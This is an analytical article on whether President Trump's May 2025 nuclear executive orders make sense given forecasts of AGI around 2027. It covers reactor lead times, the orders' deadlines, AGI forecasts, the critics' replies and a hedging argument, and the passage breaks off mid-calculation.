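# Lead times of new nuclear power and forecasts of AGI by 2027 in US energy policy

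## The nuclear orders of May 2025 and forecasts of AGI by 2027

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders, numbered 14299 to 14302, to speed up the testing, licensing and construction of nuclear reactors in the United States. An executive order lets the president direct federal agencies, but it cannot change a statute or appropriate money. One of the reasons Trump gave for wanting more nuclear power was artificial intelligence (AI). The data centres that train and run AI systems need a great deal of electricity at all hours, which nuclear plants can supply.

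In the same months, some AI developers and forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. People who think AGI will probably arrive within a few years have "short timelines". Reactors take a long time to build, and most of the capacity that the four orders could add would start up in the 2030s or later. This has led to a dispute over whether the orders make sense for a government that takes short timelines seriously.

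### Units and stages

Engineers measure a power plant's output and a data centre's demand in watts. A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt (GW), which is a thousand megawatts or a billion watts. A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts, and developers hope to build most of it in a factory. A microreactor is much smaller. The energy a plant delivers over time is measured in watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW plant that ran at full output all year would deliver 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), and one that averaged 90 percent of full output would deliver about 7.9 TWh.

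The lead time of a commercial reactor runs from the decision to pursue the plant to its first regular deliveries of electricity. The developer picks a site and a design and applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. On the two-step route, the NRC grants a construction permit and later a separate operating licence; a combined licence covers both. At some point the owners make a final investment decision, which commits the money to build. After construction, operators load the fuel and bring the reactor to criticality, the state in which the fission chain reaction sustains itself. They then raise the power in steps, connect the plant to the grid and begin regular deliveries.

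A reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat, so reaching criticality does not mean that a plant has started working. Engineers run tests in this state, called zero-power tests, to check a reactor's physics. A test reactor may never have a turbine. It may also not need an NRC licence, because the Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise some test reactors itself.

### The four orders

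AI features most heavily in Executive Order 14299, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). Trump's premise was that AI computing at military sites and national laboratories needs power that neither an attack nor a grid failure can interrupt. The order requires the defence secretary, acting through the Army, to have an Army-regulated reactor operating at a domestic military base by 30 September 2028. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), gives the timeline as "within the next three years", about four months earlier than the order's deadline.

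The same order also gave the energy secretary 90 days to choose one or more sites on DOE land for advanced reactors. He must then use every available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors there for AI infrastructure and other needs that the government counts as critical. The goal is to have an advanced reactor operating at the first site within 30 months, by 23 November 2027. This is the only 2027 date in the four orders for an operating reactor with AI as a stated purpose. Unlike the Army's date, it is a goal rather than an instruction.

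The order also directs the energy secretary to "initiate the process" of designating AI data centres at DOE facilities, or working in coordination with them, as critical defence facilities, "where appropriate". The fact sheet describes this more strongly, as a requirement to designate them. Once a data centre is designated, the power plants and lines it needs would count as defence critical electric infrastructure, a category in federal law on grid security. The secretary must also release at least 20 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) into a fuel bank for private projects authorised to build and run reactors at DOE sites for "AI and other infrastructure". HALEU is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and many advanced designs need it, though the existing US fleet does not use it. The Federal Register text gives no date for the release. Much of the rest of the order is unrelated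 to AI, including a long section on nuclear exports.

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for charging applicants by the hour and guarding against remote risks without regard to the cost. These counts do not establish that the NRC caused the decline, since a reactor also needs a utility that wants it and can pay for it.

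His remedy was a set of fixed deadlines. The NRC had nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its rules and has 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue the final version. Under the new rules, it must reach a final decision on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months of the first required step. Only a failure by the applicant can pause this time limit. The NRC must decide within a year whether an existing reactor may keep running. The trade magazine POWER's coverage page, *Executive Order 14300*, dates the NRC's 553-page licensing proposal to 1 July 2026, about four months after the nine-month deadline.

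This order also provides for a narrower NRC review of any design that the DOE or the Defense Department has already tested and shown to work safely, which gives developers a reason to build a test reactor first. It also sets the largest target in the four orders, raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050. The order mentions AI once, alongside quantum computing, as an example of an industry that uses a lot of energy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) opens by listing the purposes as reducing dependence on foreign technology, lowering regulatory barriers and supporting the domestic industry.

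Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (White House, 2025), contains the earliest reactor deadline. It requires the energy secretary to set up a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors for it, "with the goal" of bringing each to criticality by 4 July 2026, a little over 13 months after the signing. The secretary must also change the DOE's procedures so that a qualifying test reactor on DOE land can be running within two years of a substantially complete application.

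Trump placed the pilot reactors under the DOE, outside NRC licensing, on the grounds that they are for research and will not produce commercial electricity. Their purpose at this stage, according to the White House text, is "to establish fundamental technological viability". Three successful pilots would therefore add nothing to the power supply for commercial data centres, though they might shorten the path to a later commercial reactor of the same design. The order lists data centres first among future uses, followed by microchip manufacturing, petrochemicals, healthcare, desalination and hydrogen.

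Executive Order 14302 covers fuel, finance and workers. Trump opened it by citing a "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", energy independence and the need for uninterruptible power for national security (Federal Register, 2025). He also noted that 87 percent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries. Much of the order is about rebuilding the domestic supply of enriched uranium. A single sentence contains its quantities for electricity, directing the DOE to prioritize work with industry to "facilitate" 5 GW of uprates and have ten new large reactors with complete designs under construction by 2030.

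An uprate raises the output of a running reactor, so those 5 GW could reach the grid without any new plants. It is unclear from the order's wording whether the 2030 date applies to the uprates or only to the ten reactors, which are to be under construction by then. The DOE's loan office must also favour projects that restart closed plants or finish abandoned ones, but Trump set no quantity or date for these.

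The table lists the main deadlines chronologically. Where the order gives only an interval, the calendar date is counted from 23 May 2025.

| Order | Provision | Calendar date | What the date concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14300 | NRC proposes revised rules within 9 months | 23 February 2026 | A rule |
| 14301 | At least three pilot reactors reach criticality (goal) | 4 July 2026 | A test |
| 14300 | NRC issues final rules within 18 months | 23 November 2026 | A rule |
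| 14299 | Advanced reactor operates at the first DOE site within 30 months (goal) | 23 November 2027 | Delivered power, output unspecified |
| 14300 | NRC decides on new reactors within 18 months | 23 May 2028, if the process starts the day the final rules fall due | A licensing decision under the new rules |
| 14299 | Army-regulated reactor operates at a domestic base | 30 September 2028 | Delivered power, output unspecified |
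| 14302 | Ten large reactors under construction | 2030 | A start of construction |
| 14302 | 5 GW of uprates | 2030 on one reading, otherwise none | Delivered electricity |
| 14300 | US nuclear capacity reaches 400 GW | 2050 | Delivered electricity |

The two deadlines for operating reactors before 2029 set no minimum output, so a microreactor of a few megawatts would meet either one. The orders' large targets all have later deadlines or none. Going from 100 GW to 400 GW over the 25 years to 2050 would require adding an average of 12 GW a year, or about a dozen large reactors. The pace would have to be higher in the later years, because a reactor that enters construction around 2030 produces no power until it is finished.

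Each of the May 2025 nuclear orders is subject to the availability of appropriations and includes a standard clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer whose reactor runs late therefore cannot sue based on the order.

### The forecasts

The most detailed forecast of AGI by 2027 is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month narrative published on 3 April 2025, seven weeks before Trump signed the orders. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group publishes as the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, so each system helps build the next one faster.

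The milestones in AI 2027 range from a superhuman coder, which is narrower than AGI in the usual sense, to a superintelligence that goes well beyond it, so it matters which one a reader has in mind. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain has the superhuman coder in March 2027. It does the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a model better than its own typical employee. By August it has a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard as the coder for every cognitive task in AI research. A system vastly better than the best human AI researcher follows in November, and artificial superintelligence, "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", arrives in December.

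*AI 2027*, in a note added in November 2025, gives 2027 as its authors' modal (single most likely) year at the time of publication, with medians "somewhat longer". Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder alone. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The authors also allowed that the progress they placed within 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. The scenario is therefore good evidence that informed people took AGI by 2027 seriously, but weaker evidence that they thought it more likely than not. The authors have since moved their dates later.

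*AI 2027* puts the peak power demand of AI in 2026 at 38 GW worldwide, including 33 GW in the United States, or 2.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. In the story, OpenBrain alone needs 6 GW. Nuclear power appears in China, where the government puts its main AI data centre at the existing Tianwan nuclear plant.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given similar dates, both in his own name and through his company. He prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher bar for it than the usual one for AGI. Under the definition he gave in a 2024 essay and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything that a person working at a computer can do, and can carry out tasks of days or weeks on its own. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working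 at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Anthropic's statements differ in how firmly they date powerful AI. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the company published a statement in which Amodei wrote that such a "country" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. In its recommendations for a national AI plan, sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. A summary on the company's website is firmer about the nearer date and states that Anthropic "expect[s]" these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The wording sent to the government is the better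 guide to the forecast, and it describes an early possibility within a range that runs to about the end of the decade.

In an essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a warning that powerful AI may come within one to two years, which would be between early 2027 and early 2028.

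The March submission also connects a forecast of AGI by 2027 directly to energy policy. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about 5 GW by 2027, and proposed a national target of an additional 50 GW for the AI industry by then. That is about half the capacity of the US nuclear fleet, in under three years. The company asked for faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land, but did not specify a type of power plant. Anthropic has an interest in persuading the government that its need for electricity is urgent, but Amodei had given much the same dates in Paris, where he was not asking for power.

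Trump signed the four orders, none of which uses the term AGI or gives a date by which the government expects it. As far as the published record shows, neither Amodei nor Kokotajlo and his co-authors helped write them. The closest link between the forecasts and the orders is the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which received Anthropic's forecast eleven weeks before the signing. Its director is one of the officials the energy secretary must work with to carry out Executive Order 14301. The White House had therefore been told to expect powerful AI by about 2027, but this doesn't show that anyone there believed the forecast.

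## The argument that the orders do not fit a belief in AGI by 2027

Suppose that someone in the White House did accept Anthropic's forecast in the spring of 2025. That official expected powerful AI within two or three years and wanted the country to have enough electricity for it. Reactors that start up in the 2030s look like a strange thing to work on. The mismatch argument begins from this oddity and has four premises:

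1. AGI will probably arrive by about 2027.
2. The power that matters for AI is the power available by the time AGI arrives.
3. New reactors will deliver nearly all of their power in the 2030s or later.
4. Anyone who accepts these three points, and wants power for AI, will put their effort into something faster than new reactors.

The officials behind Trump's four orders put a great deal of effort into new reactors, so either they did not expect AGI by 2027, or they did and chose a poor way to prepare.

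No published critic appears to have made this whole argument against the orders. The version above is a reconstruction that combines a common complaint, that reactors are too slow to build for data centres, with a much rarer one, that they are too slow to build for AGI.

### Two forms of the argument

In the diagnostic form of the argument, an observer infers from the orders that the officials behind them do not expect AGI by 2027, whatever they may say about an AI race. The practical form is the claim that the orders would do little to help officials who expected AGI by 2027, whether or not these officials do.

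The diagnostic form of the argument depends only on what the officials believed. If they thought reactors took ten years and went ahead anyway, the inference is just as strong if reactors actually take three. The practical form depends on how long reactors actually take and on the real value of electricity after AGI. Neither form requires AGI to arrive in 2027.

| Claim | Diagnostic form | Practical form |
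|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably arrive by about 2027 | The conclusion is that officials do not believe this | Assumed for the sake of argument |
| Only power available by then matters | Officials must believe it | Must be true |
| New reactors deliver in the 2030s or later | Officials must believe it | Must be true |
| A believer would put effort elsewhere | Must be how these officials would behave | Must be the better way to get power for AI |
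| The main aim of the orders was power for AI | Needed | Needed only to count the result as a failure of the orders |

The diagnostic form of the argument is the weaker of the two. If the orders are inconsistent with a set of four or five beliefs, officials must lack at least one of those beliefs, but we cannot tell which from the orders. An official might expect AGI in 2027 and think reactors can be built quickly. Someone in the government was at least willing to set a goal of a working reactor on DOE land by November 2027. Another official might expect AGI in 2027 and think electricity will be worth even more afterwards.

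The nuclear orders alone are also a poor measure of the administration's effort. *The first US atomic rush was a bust* (Shrager, 2025, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) reported that Trump's energy orders on his first day in office mainly concerned fossil fuels, and that the administration had picked out 16 federal sites for data centres and power plants before May. An official who expected AGI soon could have backed all of this and the reactors too. To infer much about officials' beliefs from the nuclear programme, an observer would need to show that it took money, staff or attention away from faster sources. That is hard to show for an executive order, because signing one takes few resources.

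### Critics who argue from the pace of data centres

The complaint about timing dates from the day the orders were signed, when Axios' *Nuclear sector sees Trump's orders as green light* (2025) noted that large nuclear projects have a history of delays and that small modular reactors were not yet commercial. Longer critiques followed over the next year, based on how fast companies are building data centres rather than on a date for AGI.

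Shrager's July 2025 article is the most directly about the orders. She called them the most explicit government commitment yet to nuclear power for AI. She quoted Tim Judson, head of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which opposes nuclear power, as saying that the technology companies' nuclear deals concern plants that may come online in the 2030s, while the data centres are being built now. Mycle Schneider, the main contributor to an annual report on the nuclear industry, told her he doubted any SMR would be running in the Western world in ten years.

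A third person in the article, Tim Fist, matters more for the mismatch argument because he is not arguing against nuclear power. Fist works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster technological development. He estimated that the United States would need to build 90 GW for AI over five years. He thought the fastest sequence was solar with batteries and natural gas first, large-scale geothermal a couple of years later, and SMRs after that. This suggests what "elsewhere" could mean in the claim that a believer would put effort elsewhere. However, Fist's sequence still includes reactors, and his five years run to 2030.

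The article's closest reference to AGI is Judson's paraphrase of a panellist at a nuclear industry finance conference, who said that the most powerful countries and the richest companies will do everything they can to win a race to build "digital gods". This explains why a government would want reactors, but it gives no reason to think that they will come too late.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *Fission for Algorithms* in November 2025. In it, Guerra and Khlaaf put nuclear development times at "often ten to twenty years", which they say does not match the pace of AI deployment. They say the industry wants 5 to 50 GW of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about 1 GW. The 50 GW figure comes from Anthropic's March submission, which did not ask for the power to be nuclear.

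Guerra and Khlaaf fear an attempt to build reactors too soon, whereas the mismatch argument is that the reactors will come too late. They worry that the gap between what the AI industry wants and what reactor builders can do will push regulators to cut corners. They name two principles of radiation protection at risk: the assumption that any dose adds some risk in proportion to its size, and the rule that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. They are also unlikely to accept that AGI is due in 2027, since they call the industry's deadlines "often contrived" and the AI arms race "purported".

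The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, a later adaptation of the institute's report, states that nuclear timelines "cannot safely match" the pace of AI development and criticizes the government's fast-tracking. The word "safely" matters because if reactors could be built fast enough by accepting more risk, their lead time is partly a choice about safety, and somebody who thought AGI was two years away might choose differently. That would weaken the premise that reactors must arrive in the 2030s, but only if lighter regulation saves enough time.

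The best-known image for the timing problem comes from *Beyond the Hype*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Pendleton and Schuessler (2026). They compare the large technology companies' building of data centres to a sprint and nuclear power to a marathon: "Signing up for the marathon does not move the sprint's finish line". They estimate that a new nuclear plant takes ten to fifteen years from first planning to operation, and call such timelines "fundamentally misaligned" with the growth of data centres, of which more than 700 were under construction in the United States in March 2026.

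Pendleton and Schuessler give no date for AGI, though a reader with short timelines will naturally take the finish line to be AGI. They also allow that the projected growth of AI may prove to be "more hype than reality". They write about what the technology companies should do, and they are fairly positive about federal policy. They say a genuine nuclear expansion is plausible for the first time in decades, partly because of the May 2025 orders, but they doubt whether the industry has the engineers, factories and supply chains to carry it out.

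Those who make this argument also say the projects are too small to meet the projected growth in demand. If every nuclear project that the big technology companies have backed is completed, the plants would generate about 102 TWh a year. That is a little over 18 percent of the 560 TWh a year that a mid-range projection gives for growth in data-centre demand by 2035. The shortfall would exist in the mid-2030s, when some of the reactors should be running, whether or not AGI arrived in 2027.

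The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* argues that a data centre needing power in three years cannot wait a decade or more for a reactor, so its owner turns to solar and gas.

This is a good argument about any particular data centre, and it would be equally good if AGI were 30 years away. But it does not show that reactors are a poor investment for AI. Companies will presumably still be building and running data centres in 2035, and a reactor finished too late for the data centres of 2026 can supply those. To show that reactors are a poor investment, a critic needs a reason to think that power in 2035 will matter little. An early date for AGI could provide one, but only if power does not matter much after AGI.

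McNamara, an engineer writing on his personal blog, did connect the orders to AGI but drew the opposite conclusion. He welcomed them and warned that if the country stalled, others would power "the race to AGI". He evidently thought the race would still be going on when the reactors were built.

### An earlier version on a forum

The closest match to the full argument is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where AGI has long been a topic. In *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, Lao Mein (2024) had argued in June 2024, eleven months before the orders, that a shortage of power plants could soon hold back data centres. Lao Mein assumed that five million of Nvidia's H100 chips would go into service in the United States each year from 2024 to 2026. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads, the chips would need 30 GW by the end of 2026, or about 6 percent of average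 US generation. Lao Mein, who disclaimed any expertise in the field, put the lead time for a gas plant at two to three years and wrote that nuclear might take decades.

A commenter on *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* replied that there was no credible scenario in which nuclear power would make a difference: "You will have AGI first, or not that much growth in power demand."

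The argument was that electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers. An H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for a year cost about $1,800, or 6 percent of the purchase price. An owner would therefore pay well over the usual rate for electricity to avoid leaving the chip idle, and would choose whichever source could supply power first. The commenter expected that to be the grid or, where a site was too big for the grid, solar panels and batteries, with gas to fill the gaps. Cheap power over a nuclear plant's 60-year life would matter little to a buyer whose equipment loses its value in a few years.

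The comment's argument is broader than the mismatch argument because it covers both fast and slow AI progress. According to the comment, the reactors are useless for AI either way, because AGI will arrive before they do if progress is fast, and nobody will need them if it is slow. The argument therefore doesn't depend on which case is more likely.

The argument is weakest if AI is valuable enough to justify enormous data centres for many years without becoming AGI. The commenter raised this possibility, asking whether the bottleneck scenario depended on more than two million chips being worth running without amounting to transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution). Something like this has since happened. According to Pendleton and Schuessler, the large technology companies spent $443 billion on data centres in 2025 and were on course for more than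 $700 billion in 2026, with no general agreement that AGI had arrived. The claim that demand will not grow much without AGI therefore looks considerably less plausible than it did in 2024, though it is still an open question whether AGI will come before the reactors.

Another commenter in the same thread observed that people in the AI industry were talking about nuclear power and even fusion, but not natural gas, and concluded that something other than short-term cost-effectiveness must be driving their choice of topic. That seems right, but it does not show what else was driving it. Pendleton and Schuessler mention one possible reason, that nuclear power lets companies keep their public climate commitments. It is similarly difficult to infer officials' AGI timelines from their energy policy.

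### Does only the power before AGI matter?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that power matters for AI only if it is available by the time AGI arrives. This premise combines the claims that power before AGI matters a lot and that power after AGI matters little. The evidence for these two claims differs greatly in strength.

There is decent evidence that electricity limits AI companies now. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that Meta would probably build bigger chip clusters if it could get the energy. It also cites John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, as saying that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

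A limit of this kind slows companies down but doesn't necessarily determine when AGI arrives. One way round it, discussed in Epoch AI's article, is to train one model across several smaller data centres, each near a power plant with a few hundred megawatts to spare. On LessWrong, one of Lao Mein's readers pointed out that a shortage of power or chips would also push companies to look for methods that need less computing.

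In *AI 2027*, AGI arrives without any new American reactors. Anyone who found that scenario convincing already expected enough power to come from other sources. For them, extra power before AGI would mainly affect who reaches it first and by how many months.

The claim that later power matters little has less support. One possible argument for it is that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lead so large that nothing built afterwards changes the outcome. Pendleton and Schuessler describe a milder version, a "winner-take-most dynamic" in which companies that fall behind on computing capacity risk strategic irrelevance. But their point is about commercial competition, and they add that a company that overbuilds risks financial ruin. Another argument is that AGI would find quicker ways to generate electricity, making today's reactor plans obsolete. This is speculative and assumes that AI could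 speed up construction and licensing as well as design.

An obvious objection is that AI systems will still need electricity after they reach human level, as would Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On its face, the arrival of AGI seems more likely to start a very large demand for power than to end one.

At the signing, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that what the country does about electricity "in the next five years" will determine the next 50 (Daly and McDermott, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Orders To Boost Nuclear Power, Speed Up Approvals*). His remark shows how easily people confuse two ideas. It could mean that the power available by 2030 will settle the contest. It could equally mean that decisions made by 2030 will have effects for half a century, in which case reactors are a natural choice. Under either reading, the five-year period ends after 2027.

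If the deadline is strictly the end of 2027, the argument counts against many gas plants as well as reactors. The deadline was about 31 months after the signing. On Lao Mein's rough figure of two to three years, a gas plant begun on the day of the signing would have started up between May 2027 and May 2028. Someone who held strictly to AGI by 2027 therefore had reason to doubt nearly every kind of new power station, and to concentrate on existing plants, quick solar and battery projects, or something other than energy. With a deadline of 2030, most gas plants would start up in time but most new reactors would not. The argument is therefore clearest as a case against reactors in particular for people who expect AGI around 2029 or 2030, somewhat later than the forecasts that prompted it.

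### Where the replies attach

A little notation helps to show what the main replies dispute. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives before the reactors do. Let *A* be the value of the reactors' power for AI if that happens, and *B* its value if AGI comes later than the reactors. The expected value of the reactors for AI is then

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

The mismatch argument treats *p* as close to one and *A* as close to zero, which makes the whole sum small.

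Defenders of the orders can reply that reactors are a hedge against AGI arriving later. Expecting AGI "probably" by 2027 fits a *p* of 0.6 or 0.7, which leaves 30 to 40 percent of *B*, and that might be enough if *B* is large. On this reply, the first premise can be true but is too weak to support the conclusion about where effort should go.

They can also reply that AI will need the power after AGI arrives, which denies the second premise directly. If *A* is large, the argument is much weaker. If *A* is larger than *B*, the argument reverses, because a higher *p* then raises the value of the reactors and gives a person with short timelines more reason to want them than a sceptic has.

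The remaining reply is that, even if the arithmetic is right, the orders never rested on a belief in near AGI. The Office of Nuclear Energy's *9 Key Takeaways from President Trump's Executive Orders on Nuclear Energy* (2025) lists their purposes as modernising regulation, streamlining reactor testing, deploying reactors for national security and rebuilding the industrial base. Someone who takes this view can accept the diagnostic conclusion that officials did not expect AGI by 2027, but deny that it shows any inconsistency. The practical form of the argument, that the orders bring little power by 2027, would still be correct, but it would no longer be a criticism of how well the orders serve their purpose.

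## The reply that new reactors are a hedge against later AGI

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a government has to prepare for several possible dates. An official who in May 2025 saw a 60 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 still had to plan for the other 40 percent, in which AI companies might be building data centres well into the 2030s. Pendleton and Schuessler estimate that a new plant takes ten to fifteen years. At that pace, the first plants would open between 2035 and 2040 if work began at once, and between 2038 and 2043 if the official waited until early 2028 to see whether AGI had arrived.

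The strongest case for treating reactors as a hedge is that an official can expect AGI in 2027 and still want to pay now for reactors that would open in 2037, in case the forecast is wrong. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, without expecting a fire. The long lead time, which counts against reactors in the mismatch argument, is then a reason to start early. A solar farm takes much less time to build, so it can wait until the need is clear.

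Some people who take AGI in 2027 seriously recommend this kind of planning. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, said that a plan is not good if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He said the same of plans that presume there will be more time. He was writing about how to prepare for superintelligence, but the reasoning also applies to building power stations.

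Mowshowitz also points out that AI companies or governments could deliberately slow development, which would delay AGI. A government that might order a slowdown has an extra reason to prepare for late AGI, since existing AI systems would presumably keep using electricity in the meantime.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

The value of the hedge depends on how likely AGI is to arrive late. Forecasters give dates that differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events.

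The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, then earlier again in 2026. Its main milestone for much of that year was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

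*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that by August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance of arriving by October 2070. Within that range, new reactors could come far too late or run for decades before the Automated Coder arrives.

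The group's simplest method shows why the range is so wide. It extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which Lifland and colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give about November 2027, and one of ten months would give early 2030. Nobody can measure the doubling time well enough to choose confidently between these dates.

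The group's forecasts changed again in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. This study was the biggest single influence on Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

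Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

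In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam rejects the trend that many forecasts of early AGI extrapolate. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than the benchmarks and that AI completes much shorter tasks in it. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. However, Naam used little data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so AI may be speeding up research much more at one company than at the others.

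Two larger groups of forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass several specific tests, including a conversation test and a video game. About 1,900 people had a combined forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The tests for this are harder and include assembling a model car, so a system that could do every desk job but could not control a robot would fail.

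*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the latest date, a median of 2050 from its panel of AI experts. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Half of that 80 percent is roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, although no single expert need hold exactly that view.

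| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
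| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, if before 2100 | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

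Averaging these dates would be a mistake, because they are for different events and rest on different assumptions. An Automated Coder could arrive years before an AI that does every desk job well, and a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible pace doesn't predict what will happen. The midpoint between August 2028 and 2050, about 2039, doesn't correspond to any of the forecasts. None of them predicts when, if ever, a reactor's electricity will lose its value, which is the date that matters most to its owner.

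There is some reason to discount the latest dates for AGI. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This tested only short-range forecasts, and people who were wrong about 2026 could still be right about 2050. Todd is also a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that gives AI risk a high priority. An earlier review of five groups of forecasters, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, was more cautious, judging none of the forecasts especially reliable and concluding that they neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

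Forecasts of AGI change quickly, which is an argument for hedging. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before METR's report and 2027 after it. A government cannot start and stop a ten-year reactor programme each time a good forecaster changes an estimate by three years.

### What the hedge is worth

A small example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to build. A plant costs 1 unit, and its power for AI is worth 1.5 units if AGI comes after the plant. If AGI comes first, that power is worth nothing, which is the assumption the mismatch argument depends on. In the earlier notation, *A* is 0, *B* is 1.5 and *p* is the chance that AGI comes first.

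An official who commits to the whole plant now can expect an average gain of

1.5(1 − *p*) − 1.

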